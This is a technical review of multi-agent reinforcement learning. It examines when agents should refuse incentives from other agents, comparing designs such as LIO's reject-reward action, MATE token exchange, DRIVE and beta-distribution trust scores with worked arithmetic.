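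This reason for refusing applies only if givers track what recipients owe them. LIO givers don't, so accepting their incentives creates no debt.

People sometimes refuse gifts because they sense that the giver expects something in return. *Fishy Gifts* (Ong, 2009) describes a drug company representative who gave medical residents at Yale reference books worth $150 each, then remarked that "one hand washes the other". By the next day, the residents had returned half the books. The remark didn't change the books' value, but it made clear that the company wanted a favour back. In Ong's model, two feelings discourage people from accepting such gifts, shame at taking a possible bribe and guilt at not returning the favour. The incident is only an anecdote, and the residents' explanations come from an informal survey by the director of their programme.

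### Refusing now to get better offers later

A recipient known to refuse low offers may receive higher ones. Economists study this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In a single round, a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount. Yet most human proposers offer 40–50% of the sum, and about half of responders reject offers below 30%.

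Rejecting a low offer can be profitable when offers are repeated. Suppose a proposer would offer a low amount $l$ in every round, but one rejection raises all later offers to $h$. If each round is followed by another with probability δ, accepting every offer brings $l/(1-\delta)$ in expectation, while rejecting the first and accepting the rest brings $\delta h/(1-\delta)$. Rejecting is better if δ is greater than $l/h$. With offers of 0.1 and 0.4, this means the chance of another round must be above 25%.

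*Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) studies proposers who offer a high share whenever the responder demanded one in the previous round. If the expected number of rounds exceeds a critical value, fair play is stable between these proposers and responders who always demand the high share. In shorter games, fairness depends on responders who demand the share they were last offered.

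Reputation can also make it rational to refuse when the two players never meet again. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) simulated 100 players who met in pairs to split a sum of 1. Each player offered a fixed amount $p$ as proposer, rejected any offer below $q$ as responder, and played each role 50 times on average. Players with higher payoffs left more offspring, which inherited their strategy with small random changes. When players had no information about past deals, $p$ and $q$ both evolved to nearly zero.

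Nowak and colleagues then let a fraction $w$ of the players learn of each accepted deal. Proposers offered the smaller of their own $p$ and the lowest amount they knew the responder had accepted. Occasionally they offered slightly less, to find responders who would settle for it. As $w$ rose, offers and demands moved close to one half. A player who accepted a low offer earned something immediately but got lower offers later from everyone who heard about it.

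A simplified version with only a high offer $h$ and a low offer $l$ shows how little information this takes. Let $a$ be the average amount by which generous proposers cut their offers to responders who would accept less. The population is split between fair players, who offer and demand $h$, and others, who offer and accept $l$. The fair players take over if the others start out as less than $1-h+a$ of the population. With $h$ = 0.4 and $a$ = 0.1, the fair players need a starting share of just over 30%.

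The model makes the strong assumptions that news about accepted deals is always true and that proposers always use it. Nowak and colleagues also require that $p+q$ be at most 1, so that nobody demands more as a responder than they would keep as a proposer. They note that without this limit, proposers with full information would end up offering almost everything. The record concerns the recipient's conduct, whereas Chelărescu proposed refusing incentives because of the giver's conduct.

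*Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (2014) objects to this explanation of fairness. Since players take both roles equally often, any strategy that everyone shares gives each of them half the money on average. The paper therefore concludes that reputation doesn't by itself produce a preference for high offers. This is right about the population as a whole, but an individual known to accept less than everyone else is still worse off. The size of the offer also matters much more when the roles are fixed, as in the asymmetric Escape Room.

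Reputation isn't necessary for fairness either. *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game* (2014) reports that fair offers can evolve without it if players decide probabilistically and may continue after a rejection.

A recipient gains from a tough reputation only if givers respond to refusals by offering more. A LIO giver might offer less. If the recipient ignores every incentive below some threshold, a small increase that stays below the threshold has no effect on what the recipient learns. The giver's gradient then contains only the penalty for giving, which pushes the incentive towards zero.

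### Refusals in the laboratory

People also refuse payments when they can't gain a reputation by refusing. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, had pairs of students compete for a prize of 60. Each student could spend money to compete, and their chance of winning equalled their share of the total spending. In theory, each spends 15 and can expect to earn 15. Before the contest, one player could offer the other a side payment to stay out. The experimenters matched the students anonymously with a new partner in each of 30 rounds.

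In the binding treatment, a responder who accepted the payment couldn't then compete. In the non-binding treatment, responders could take the money and compete anyway. Theory predicts a binding offer of 15, which the responder accepts, and a non-binding offer of zero.

| | No payments | Non-binding | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | – | 11.0 | 26.2 |
| Offers refused | – | 28% | 32.5% |
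| Contests avoided | 0% | 14.4% | 67.5% |
| Joint earnings, out of 60 | 1.4 | 18.7 | 42.8 |

Responders refused nearly a third of binding offers, and these refusals were expensive. The average refused offer was 23.3, while players who went on to compete earned only about 3.5 on average. A refusal also couldn't improve a student's later offers, because the next partner didn't know about it. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some students enjoyed winning, and that others rejected offers they found unfair. These reasons depend on caring about more than money, so they don't apply to an agent that maximises its return.

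Responders as a group may still have gained. Kimbrough and Sheremeta think the high refusal rate raised offers, and responders in the binding treatment earned 20.1 on average, compared with the predicted 15. If so, each refuser gave up a payment, and most of the benefit went to other responders.

Unlike binding offers, non-binding offers let a responder accept without giving anything up. Most of the non-binding offers that responders refused were zero. They refused only 43 of the 370 positive ones, perhaps to signal that they would stay out of the contest for a larger sum. The experiment tests refusal without reputation.

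### Mistaking a payment for good advice

Recipients can also go wrong by treating a payment as evidence of the action's value. Suppose an action is worth +1 to the recipient with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise, so its expected value is −0.6. A giver offers 0.5 for it. The total expected value is −0.1, so the recipient should refuse. But if the recipient believes that givers only pay for good actions, it might raise its estimate of that probability to 0.5. It would then expect to gain 0.5, accept, and lose 0.1 on average.

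A recipient makes a mistake when it treats a payment as evidence that the action itself is valuable. If it keeps the payment separate from its estimate of the action's value, it doesn't need a general rule of refusal and can accept any payment that makes up for what it loses by acting. A policy-gradient learner can't keep the two separate, because it learns only from the sum of the payment and its other rewards. If one partner has paid it to pull levers, it may also pull them in a similar room with a partner who never pays. Excluding payments from the learning signal prevents this, but it also prevents the agent from learning anything from them. That loss is serious if the giver knows more than the recipient and wants the same outcome, because its payments are then good evidence of the action's value.

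### What refusal costs

Refusing a payment gives up a gain if the payment is certain, exceeds the opportunity cost, and has no effect on later behaviour or offers. An agent that meets a giver once and can check the payment before acting usually has no reason to refuse. Refusal can also hurt others. In Escape Room, a recipient that turns down a reliable offer of 2 gives up 1, and the pair gives up a joint reward of 9.

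This objection is strongest against refusing everyone. Suppose a fraction $g$ of givers reliably pay 2 for pulling the lever, while the rest promise 2 and pay nothing. A recipient that accepts every offer earns $2g-1$ per offer on average. One that refuses every offer earns 0, and one that can tell the givers apart earns $g$:

| Share of reliable givers | Accept all | Refuse all | Accept only reliable givers |
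|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |

Refusing everyone beats accepting everyone only if most givers are unreliable. Telling reliable givers from unreliable ones is better than either policy, but it adds little when almost all givers pay. The figures in the last column don't include what the recipient loses while finding out who is reliable. A recipient that has only its own experience as evidence has to pull the lever for some givers who won't pay.

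## How can refusal be built into a learning agent?

Researchers have built two kinds of learning agent that can reject another agent's reward and have proposed a third, but none of the three uses the giver's track record. The first kind can reject a reward as an extra action alongside its ordinary moves. The second responds to each incoming reward with a reward or a fine of its own. The third would decide whether to accept a reward by predicting how accepting it would change its own policy.

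### Four design choices

Any such design has to settle who decides, when, whether refusal is all-or-nothing, and what a refused incentive costs the giver. A small change to the recipient's formula covers most of the options:

$$r^j = r^{j,\text{env}} + \sum_{i \neq j} w_i\, r^j_{\eta^i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the recipient puts on incentives from giver *i*. In Yang and colleagues' system every weight is 1. All-or-nothing refusal allows only weights of 0 or 1.

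A weight between 0 and 1 weakens an incentive without removing it. Suppose cooperating lowers the recipient's reward by 1, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and the giver sends 1.5 in return. With a weight of 0.6, the incentive counts as 0.9, so the recipient still drifts towards defection, but at a tenth of the speed it would without incentives. The giver can make up for the low weight by sending more. If everything it sends is deducted from its own reward, a giver that the recipient distrusts has to give up more to get the same effect. Unlike a fixed threshold, a weight also lets a LIO giver keep learning, because a slightly larger incentive still has an effect, though a weaker one.

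The recipient's policy, a fixed rule, a separately trained function, or an outsider such as the system's operator can decide whether to refuse a reward. Even a crude fixed rule could help. *PIMbot* (2023), a study of manipulation among learning robots, points out that recipients do no "sanity check" on incoming incentives, so an adversary can send one that is far larger than every other reward and discourages the others from acting at all. Ignoring any incentive above a set size would limit this attack, even if the recipient didn't know who sent it. But the study also warns that an agent can hurt the group by ignoring incentives.

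An agent that decides whether to refuse before acting can still choose a different action, but it needs an offer to judge, and LIO givers don't announce their incentives. If it decides after acting, it can see what the giver sent, but it has already taken the loss from the action. If it waits until just before the learning update, it can check whether the giver sent rewards throughout the episode, but by then refusing only affects what it learns.

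The last choice matters because a giver that pays even for refused incentives has a reason to avoid refusals. It also loses money on every mistaken one. The three designs differ on most of these points:

| Design | Who decides | When | How much it refuses | What a refused incentive costs the giver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject-reward action | The recipient's policy | Together with its move | All incentives at that step | The full amount |
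| Token exchange (MATE) | A fixed test of the recipient's own situation | After acting | Nothing: the token still counts | A fine of one token |
| Two-level recipient (proposed) | A second trained function | Before the learning update | Unspecified | Unspecified |

### The reject-reward action

Chelărescu gave LIO agents an extra action called "reject-reward". An agent that takes this action discards all incoming incentives, but the givers still lose what they sent. Chelărescu hoped givers would learn to send at least the recipient's opportunity cost, because recipients would reject anything less.

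The experiment tested refusal without reputation. It used the version of Escape Room in which the door gives a reward of only 1.1, where one LIO agent had exploited the other. With the reject action, exploitation fell, and both agents ended up standing at the start with a return of 0.

The fall in exploitation is less impressive than it sounds, because switching off incentives altogether would have scored just as well. The metric compares each agent with independent learners, which also get 0 in this game, so it is zero whenever the agents stop dealing with each other.

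Chelărescu attributes the lost cooperation to the giver's failure to settle on a fair incentive, but doesn't investigate what caused that failure. The explanations below are inferences from the design.

The first is that there was very little to share, since only a payment between 1 and 1.1 suits both agents. LIO's incentives in Escape Room range from 0 to 2, so the acceptable band is a twentieth of the range. In the original game, where the door pays 10, any payment from 1 up to the cap would suit both. The narrow band can't be the full explanation, because LIO agents without the reject action did open the door in the same game. But they did so without a fair payment, at one agent's expense. If refusal rules out the unfair arrangement and the fair one is hard to find, the agents are left standing still.

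Deducting refused incentives from the giver's reward makes the fair arrangement even harder. Suppose the giver sends $x$ each time the recipient pulls the lever, and the recipient rejects a fraction $\rho$ of these incentives. The recipient at least breaks even if $(1-\rho)x \ge 1$, and the giver does if $x \le 1.1$. Both conditions can hold only if $\rho$ is at most about 9%. If only accepted incentives were deducted, the giver could send more to make up for the rejections, and both agents could at least break even for $\rho$ up to 50%, the limit set by the cap of 2 on incentives.

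Exploration alone could push the rejection rate above 9%, which is too high for any fair deal. LIO agents sometimes act at random, and if every move has an accepting and a rejecting version, half of these random moves are rejections. An agent that explores more than about 18% of the time would therefore exceed the 9% limit. The exploration rate declines during training, but the giver has to discover the effect of its incentives while that rate is still high.

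The action also discards all incentives, whoever sent them. This can't explain the result, since each agent in a two-player game has only one possible giver. But in a larger group, an agent that rejected one exploitative giver would also lose the rewards from every reliable one.

A more basic problem is that the recipient has no direct way to learn when to reject. LIO's incentives are never negative, so for any given move, an agent that accepts gets at least as much reward in that episode as one that rejects. Ordinary learning therefore discourages rejection whenever the incentive is above zero. Any benefit from rejecting comes in later episodes, through a better policy. Chelărescu modelled the reject action on "give-reward" actions, which have the same problem.

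So the extra action might have disrupted the exchange without the agents learning to refuse bad deals. The thesis is also unclear about how the action works. Its conclusion describes an agent rejecting rewards while it makes an ordinary move, but its formal definition lists "reject-reward" as an alternative to the other moves. Under that definition, an agent could never refuse the payment for pulling the lever, because it can't do both in one step. Rejecting would be a second way of standing still, so an untrained agent would stand still half the time instead of a third.

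The thesis doesn't report the number of training runs, the variation between them, how often agents chose to reject, or how large the incentives were. It also doesn't specify whether the giver could see a rejection before deciding what to send. A useful control would add an action with the same name but no effect. If cooperation still collapsed, refusal would not be the cause. Repeating the experiment with a larger reward at the door, and charging givers only for accepted incentives, would test the first two explanations.

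### Answering a reward with a reward or a fine

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange, or MATE. Agents send each other tokens, which are incentives of one fixed size $x$. Each agent also learns a value function $\hat V$, a forecast of its future return, and uses it to judge whether its situation has improved:

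$$MI = r + \gamma \hat{V}(\text{next situation}) - \hat{V}(\text{current situation})$$

If *MI* is zero or more, the last step went at least as well as the agent expected. After every step of the game, the agents go through two phases:

1. In the request phase, each agent whose *MI* is at least zero sends a token to all its neighbours.
2. In the response phase, each neighbour adds the token to its own reward and recalculates its *MI*. If the result is at least zero, it accepts and sends back $+x$. Otherwise it rejects and sends back $-x$.

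Each agent then learns from its environmental reward plus the largest token it received and the lowest response it got:

$$\hat{r} = r + \max_j x_j + \min_j y_j$$

Here $x_j$ is a token from neighbour *j* and $y_j$ is that neighbour's response. Only the lowest response counts, so one dissatisfied neighbour is enough to penalise the sender. The formula keeps the total between $r-x$ and $r+2x$, however many neighbours there are.

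A MATE agent that rejects a token still learns from it, since the token stays in the formula either way. What the design calls rejection is therefore a fine on the giver, and does nothing to keep the incentive out of the recipient's learning. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, work out what this does to the prisoner's dilemma. With Yang and colleagues' payoffs and a token of 1, an agent gets:

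| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 (was −1) | −2 (was −3) |
| Agent defects | −1 (was 0) | −2 (was −2) |

When one agent defects and the other cooperates, the defector's reward of 0 is a good result, so it sends the cooperator a token. The token raises the cooperator's reward from −3 to −2, which is still worse than it expected, so it keeps the token and sends back a fine. Against a cooperator, cooperating is now clearly better than defecting, and against a defector it is no worse. If the token were worth less than 1, defecting would again be the better choice against a defector.

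A sender loses reward only when its token is rejected; if the token is accepted, the sender loses nothing and receives another token in return. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that this exchange creates reward from nothing, which changes the underlying game. The results may not hold where the payments have to come from a real budget.

MATE doesn't single out particular givers either. All tokens are the same size, so a recipient responds the same way to every sender at a given step. A recipient that one agent has just harmed may therefore fine two others that weren't involved. It also keeps no record of past fines, which Phan and colleagues present as forgiveness, so it treats a giver that has caused harm a hundred times like a newcomer. MATE thus provides evidence about immediate feedback between agents, but not about reputation or refusal in the strict sense.

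### How well MATE works

Phan and colleagues ran each method 20 times in three social dilemmas. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, MATE reached about the same high level of cooperation as LIO, while ordinary learners and agents with a simple gifting action ended up defecting.

The second game was Coin, in which two or four agents collect coins of different colours. An agent gains 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin is another agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. MATE earned the highest total reward in both versions, and its agents were the most likely to leave other agents' coins alone. LIO came second. In the two-agent version, one LIO agent seems to have collected most of the coins while rewarding the other for staying away.

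In Harvest, where apples regrow more slowly as agents pick them, most methods did about equally well with six agents. With twelve agents, performance under LIO, gifting and ordinary learning improved at first, then declined as agents tagged each other out of the game to get the apples. MATE stayed stable and had the highest total reward.

The results depended on how an agent judged its situation. Phan and colleagues also tried a simpler test that compared the agent's latest reward with its average so far. This version ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and did worst of all the learning methods in twelve-agent Harvest. An agent that judges only by its latest reward can miss harm that shows up later, such as a shortage of apples.

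In tests of rule-breaking, one agent either ignored the exchange completely, sent no tokens, or sent tokens but ignored the responses and so escaped any fine. In four-agent Coin, each deviation lowered the group's total reward, and ignoring the exchange completely lowered it most, but the total stayed above that of ordinary learners. In twelve-agent Harvest, where agents communicate only with those nearby, no deviation made a noticeable difference.

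These deviators skip steps but don't lie. For instance, none of them rejects a token it should have accepted in order to fine a rival. The experiments also measure the group's performance rather than the deviator's own return, so they don't show whether an agent benefits from breaking the rules.

MATE still worked fairly well when messages were lost. Phan and colleagues made each sending and receiving step fail with a probability of up to 80%. In Harvest, failure rates up to 40% had little effect. In Coin, performance began to fall at 10%, but the group's average total stayed at or above zero even at 80%, while LIO's fell below that of agents moving at random.

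One weakness is that the results depend on the size of the token. In four-agent Coin, a token of 1 worked much better than 0.25, 0.5, 2 or 4. With larger tokens, a single agent often "bribed" all the others to move away, then collected the coins alone. In Harvest, tokens above 2 led agents to stand around rewarding each other instead of picking apples. The test of improvement doesn't stop this, because a large enough token makes any situation look like an improvement.

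### Setting the size of the incentive automatically

Three later systems replace the fixed token. Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *MEDIATE*, let each agent adjust its token as its forecast of future reward changes, then have the agents agree on a common value. They first showed the need for agreement in two-agent Coin, where cooperation was highest when both agents used tokens of 1 or both used 2, and fell as the gap between their tokens widened. The agent with the larger token had more influence over the other.

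To agree on a value without revealing their own, the agents use secret sharing. Each splits its token into parts that add up to the whole and hands them out to its neighbours. Each neighbour adds up the parts it receives and passes on the sum, and from these sums everybody can calculate the average. The results, averaged over eight runs, include a version in which agents adjust their tokens without agreeing on them:

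| Method | Two-agent Coin with smaller rewards: share of own coins | Six-agent Coin: share of own coins | Harvest: total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIATE, shared value replaces each agent's own | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1212 |
| MEDIATE, agents keep updating their own value | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1232 |
| Automatic tokens, no agreement | 0.86 | 0.18 | 1204 |
| MATE, token of 1 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1177 |
| LIO | 0.69 | 0.17 | 1192 |
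| Ordinary learners | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1220 |

In six-agent Coin, almost all the gain came from agreement, since automatic tokens without agreement did barely better than ordinary learning. In Harvest, the incentives made little difference, and MATE did slightly worse than no incentives.

MEDIATE hasn't been tested against agents that cheat, and its averaging looks easy to abuse. If five agents report a token of 1, a sixth that reports 7 raises the average from 1 to 2. Secret sharing makes this harder to catch because no agent sees what the others reported.

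In *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange* (Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, 2026), agents share their *MI* values. An agent that has just earned a reward adds up these values for itself and its neighbours. If the sum has risen since the previous step, the agent sends a token equal to the rise, and if it has fallen, the agent lowers its own reward by twice the fall. In four-agent Coin, with only five runs per method, total reward was about 50% higher than under MATE with a token of 1, and slightly higher than with a hand-tuned token of 1.5. Without the self-punishment, the agents didn't learn to cooperate, so accepting and rejecting tokens was not enough alone.

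DRIVE, a system by Altmann, Phan and colleagues, removes the accept-or-reject decision altogether. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts it from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. With two agents, the difference is added to the first agent's reward and subtracted from the neighbour's. If one player in the prisoner's dilemma keeps defecting against a cooperator, the defector reports 0 and the cooperator's average is −3. The difference of −3 swaps their payoffs, so the defector gets −3 and the cooperator gets 0.

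A single lapse is penalized less. After a long stretch of mutual cooperation, the victim's average reward is close to −1, so a defector ends up with about −1, the same as if it had cooperated, instead of 0. DRIVE therefore records the recipient's average reward over the current round of training, but not who was responsible for it.

DRIVE adapts to changes in the scale of rewards because its agents exchange differences in reward. Altmann and colleagues varied the scale during training in four ways, including a steady rise and a gradual decay. Agents using DRIVE kept cooperating, apart from brief dips when the rewards came close to zero. Cooperation among agents using MATE fell sharply in almost every case, sometimes below that of ordinary learners.

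The drawback is that DRIVE trusts what neighbours report. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could send false differences and so impose undeserved penalties. When an agent has many neighbours, DRIVE uses the lowest reported difference, so one dishonest neighbour is enough to cause such a penalty. The move from fixed tokens to reported values has made these systems more adaptable, but it has also given dishonest agents more information to falsify.

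### A recipient that predicts its own learning

Chelărescu's thesis ends by proposing a recipient that would work out how accepting an incentive will change its own policy and whether it gains from the change, much as a LIO giver works out how an incentive will affect the recipient's policy and the giver's own return. At the lower level, the recipient would update its policy on the incentives it accepts. At the upper level, it would adjust a rejection function to increase its own return after that update.

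This would fix the main flaw of the reject action, since the recipient would see how accepting a reward affects its later behaviour. It should also be easier to build than a LIO giver in one respect, because the recipient already has its own parameters, while a LIO giver has to know or estimate another agent's.

The thesis gives no equations, but the prisoner's dilemma shows roughly what such a recipient would do. Suppose the giver sends $x$ for cooperating in the first episode and $x'$ in the second, and the recipient puts a weight $w$ on the first incentive when it learns. By the exact learning step given earlier, its probability of cooperating changes in proportion to $wx - 1$. Each additional act of cooperation then brings it $x' - 1$ in the second episode, counting the incentive in full. The effect of the weight on its next return $J$ is therefore

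$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w} \;\propto\; x\,(x' - 1)$$

The recipient raises the weight it gives to incentives if the next one will exceed what it loses by cooperating, and lowers it otherwise. For example, cooperating might reduce the recipient's own reward by 1, and a giver might cut its incentive from 1.5 to 0.8. A recipient that accepts the 0.8 learns from a net loss of only 0.2, so it unlearns cooperation slowly. A recipient that refuses it learns from the full loss of 1 and unlearns cooperation five times as fast. Refusal therefore protects the recipient from a giver that offers just enough to keep it cooperating longer at a loss.

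The recipient has no such protection if the giver stops giving rewards altogether. Then $x$ is zero and there is nothing to refuse, so the recipient unlearns at the ordinary speed. It also wouldn't have refused earlier, since each reward of 1.5 was followed by another until the last one. To protect itself against a giver that stops once the habit has formed, the recipient would have to look more than one update ahead and predict how long the rewards will continue. It can't predict that from its own learning rule, but it might be able to from a record of how the giver treated earlier recipients.

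As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a working version of this recipient. It would have to keep adjusting its refusals to the giver's incentives while the giver adjusted those incentives in response. Chelărescu suggests that methods for modelling other agents' reasoning could become relevant here.

### Refusal based on reputation

There also appears to be no published system that lets a learning agent accept or refuse another agent's incentives based on the giver's reputation. In 2020, Yang and colleagues suggested that a recipient might accept only some incentives, based on its appraisal of the other agents, but this idea appears to be untested. Several existing systems have some of the parts such an agent would need.

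In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an agent's reward depends partly on the reputation its neighbours assign to it. The neighbours learn to assign reputations that raise their own later rewards, much as a LIO giver learns to set its incentives. Reputation is therefore a kind of incentive, and the agent cannot refuse it. *Gossip Agents* (2026) similarly combines agents' private opinions of one another into a reputation that affects each agent's reward. These opinions spread through a changing network, so an agent's reward can depend on what others have passed on about it.

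*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes agents that learn how to assess others and how to act on those assessments from environmental rewards alone, which don't include reputation. This is closer to what refusal needs, because the agents use reputation to make decisions. But they decide only how to behave in the game, and are offered no incentives that they could refuse.

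*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* comes closest to using a separate weight for each giver. Each agent divides its reward among itself and the others, using weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 and reflect its relationship with each of them. These weights control what an agent gives away, whereas a reputation-based recipient would need weights on what it receives. Those weights wouldn't have to add up to 1, since the recipient could trust everybody or nobody.

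Adding such weights to a LIO recipient would take few changes. The recipient would keep a record for each giver, compute $w_i$ from it after each episode, and multiply that giver's incentives by $w_i$ before the learning update. Unlike with the reject action, the policy wouldn't have to discover refusal by trial and error, and the recipient could distrust one giver and still receive the others' rewards. The arithmetic of the 1.1 Escape Room also suggests subtracting only the weighted incentive from the giver's own reward, at least while the recipient is still learning whom to trust. Otherwise, when the recipient's early weights are low, an honest giver could have to give up more reward than it would gain from a fair deal.

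## How does a giver's record become a decision to accept or refuse?

A recipient can use a giver's record to estimate how likely the giver is to deliver a promised reward, then accept the offer if the expected reward at least equals what the recipient would lose by doing what the giver wants. It is harder to decide what belongs in the record and how to treat a giver that has no record yet. Most of the methods come from work on reputation systems for online markets and file sharing, rather than work on learners that can refuse incentives.

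### What counts as good conduct

A recipient could judge a giver's conduct by whether the giver kept its promise, whether the payment covered the recipient's opportunity cost, or whether the recipient ended up with a higher return than it would have earned alone. Chelărescu calls an incentive fair if it at least equals the opportunity cost, but measures exploitation by the shortfall in return. These tests can disagree:

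| What the giver does | Promise kept? | Opportunity cost covered? | Recipient better off than alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises and pays 0.5 for pulling the lever, in the 1.1 Escape Room | Yes | No | No |
| Does the same in the original Escape Room | Yes | No | Yes |
| Promises 2 for pulling the lever but pays 1.5, in the original Escape Room | No | Yes | Yes |
| Promises and pays ε for playing centre, in Jackson and Wilkie's second game | Yes | Yes | No |

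In the second row, the recipient gets −0.5, which is better than the −1 that independent learners get but worse than the 0 it could have had by standing still. In the last row, Ann has committed to a move that leaves Bob with at most ε. Her payment covers his opportunity cost, but he could have had 2 without payments.

The return matters most to the recipient, but judging a giver by it requires estimating what the return would have been without incentives. Chelărescu estimated this by training a separate set of agents without them. A recipient in use has only one history. It could refuse all incentives in a random sample of episodes and compare its returns, but earlier incentives have already changed its policy, so the comparison wouldn't show what it would have learned without them.

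Whether a giver kept its promise is much easier to check, because the recipient only has to compare the reward with the offer. But a giver can build a perfect record by promising very little, so the recipient can use the record only to predict whether the giver will keep its promise, and judge the size of each offer separately. To do this, the recipient must know the offer before it acts, but the givers in Yang and colleagues' system announce nothing.

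### From a record to a trust score

Let α be the amount of good evidence about a giver and β the amount of bad evidence. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, use these quantities to score human trainers who reward a learning agent:

$$\text{belief} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+2}, \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta+2}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{\alpha+\beta+2}$$

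The three add up to 1, and uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. The trust score τ is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty. That share is the base rate, the probability of good conduct that the recipient assumes before it has any evidence. With a base rate of one half, the score is

$$\tau = \frac{\alpha+1}{\alpha+\beta+2}$$

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, derive the same formula from probability theory. They start by treating every probability of good conduct between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then update this prior with each observation. The result is a beta distribution, and τ is its expected value. After seven good outcomes and one bad one, the score is 8/10. The prior has the same effect as adding one good and one bad outcome to the record, so a single good outcome doesn't give a score of 100%.

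Two givers can have the same score but records of very different lengths. A giver that kept 1 of 2 promises and a giver that kept 100 of 200 both score 1/2, but the uncertainty is 0.5 for the first and about 0.01 for the second.

The base rate of one half is only a default. A recipient that knows that only one giver in five is reliable should use 0.2. A stranger then scores 0.2 instead of 0.5, and one kept promise raises the score to about 0.47 instead of 0.67.

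The evidence can be fractional. Jøsang and Ismail let a transaction count as partly good and partly bad, and suggest giving valuable transactions more weight. If a giver promises 2 and pays 1.5, the recipient could add 0.75 to α and 0.25 to β. Guo and colleagues can't directly observe whether a trainer was right, so their system infers it from the trainers' combined feedback and adds less evidence when the inference is less certain. A recipient that judges givers by an estimated counterfactual could also add less evidence when its estimate is less certain.

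### The acceptance threshold

Suppose a giver offers $x$ for an action with opportunity cost $c$, and pays nothing if it breaks its promise. The recipient's expected gain from accepting is $\tau x - c$. A risk-neutral recipient, which cares only about this average, should accept if

$$\tau x \ge c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \tau \ge \frac{c}{x}$$

The acceptance threshold is therefore the opportunity cost divided by the payment. No experiment has tested this rule in Escape Room, but the game illustrates how much the threshold depends on the payment. Pulling the lever costs 1. In the 1.1 version, the giver can afford to pay at most 1.1, so the giver's trust score must be at least 10/11 for the recipient to accept. With the default prior, a giver reaches that score with nine kept promises and none broken, or with nineteen kept and one broken. In the original game, a payment of 2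 requires a score of only one half, which a stranger already has.

| Payment | Score needed | Kept promises needed, with none broken | Kept promises needed, with one broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.952 | 19 | 39 |
| 1.1 | 0.909 | 9 | 19 |
| 1.5 | 0.667 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The first row splits the gain in the 1.1 game equally, so each agent gets 0.05. A split that is fairer to the giver therefore doubles the record the giver needs.

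If all the offers are the same size, the rule can also be written in terms of what the recipient has earned from the giver so far:

$$\alpha x - c(\alpha+\beta) \;\ge\; 2c - x$$

The left side is the recipient's total gain from its past deals with the giver. With a payment of 2, the right side is zero, so the recipient keeps dealing as long as it hasn't lost overall. It refuses as soon as it has a net loss of 1, which limits its loss from any one giver to 1. With a payment of 1.1, it accepts only if it has already gained 0.9 from the giver.

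The rule leaves out what happens after the deal. If accepting leaves the recipient with a habit that lowers its later payoff by $h$ on average, the expected payment must cover $c + h$. In the 1.1 game, even a fully trusted giver's payment couldn't make up for a habit that lowers the later payoff by more than 0.1.

The rule also ignores uncertainty, except through the prior. A more cautious recipient could compare the threshold with its belief instead of its trust score. It would refuse any payment offered by a stranger, and would accept a payment of 2 only after the giver had kept two promises.

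The recipient could also use the trust score to weight a giver's incentives when it learns. But this counts the giver's unreliability twice, since an unreliable giver already sends less on average. Suppose that when the recipient pulls the lever, at a cost of 1, a giver pays it 2 only 60% of the time. The average payment of 1.2 covers the cost, but a weight of 0.6 reduces it to 0.72, and the recipient learns to stop pulling. It could avoid this by giving full weight to incentives from givers who meet the trust threshold and none to the rest.

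### Old evidence and broken promises

The beta model assumes that each partner has a fixed probability of behaving well, as ElSalamouny (2009) points out. A giver that is still learning doesn't fit this assumption. Yang and colleagues periodically tested a giver in Cleanup against scripted agents. Up to episode 35,000, it gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for a shot that missed the waste. After episode 40,000, it also rewarded misses, probably because its training partner had stopped missing. A giver may also stop giving rewards once the recipient has formed a habit, and a long record of earlier rewards would hide the change.

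Jøsang and Ismail therefore give older evidence less weight. Before adding the latest outcome, the recipient multiplies both α and β by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 keeps all evidence at full weight, and a factor of 0 keeps only the latest outcome. Suppose a giver keeps 25 promises and then breaks every later one. Without forgetting, its score falls below one half only after the 26th breach. With a factor of 0.9, this happens after the seventh.

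Forgetting also limits how high a score can get. Under steady good conduct, α approaches $1/(1-\lambda)$ but never passes it, so the score can't exceed

$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{2-\lambda}{3-2\lambda}$$

This maximum is 0.857 for a factor of 0.8, 0.917 for 0.9 and 0.990 for 0.99. In the 1.1 Escape Room, a recipient with a factor of 0.8 would never accept, however reliable the giver. With a factor of 0.9, it would need 22 kept promises in a row instead of nine. A deal with such a small margin requires a long memory, which makes the recipient slow to notice that a giver has changed.

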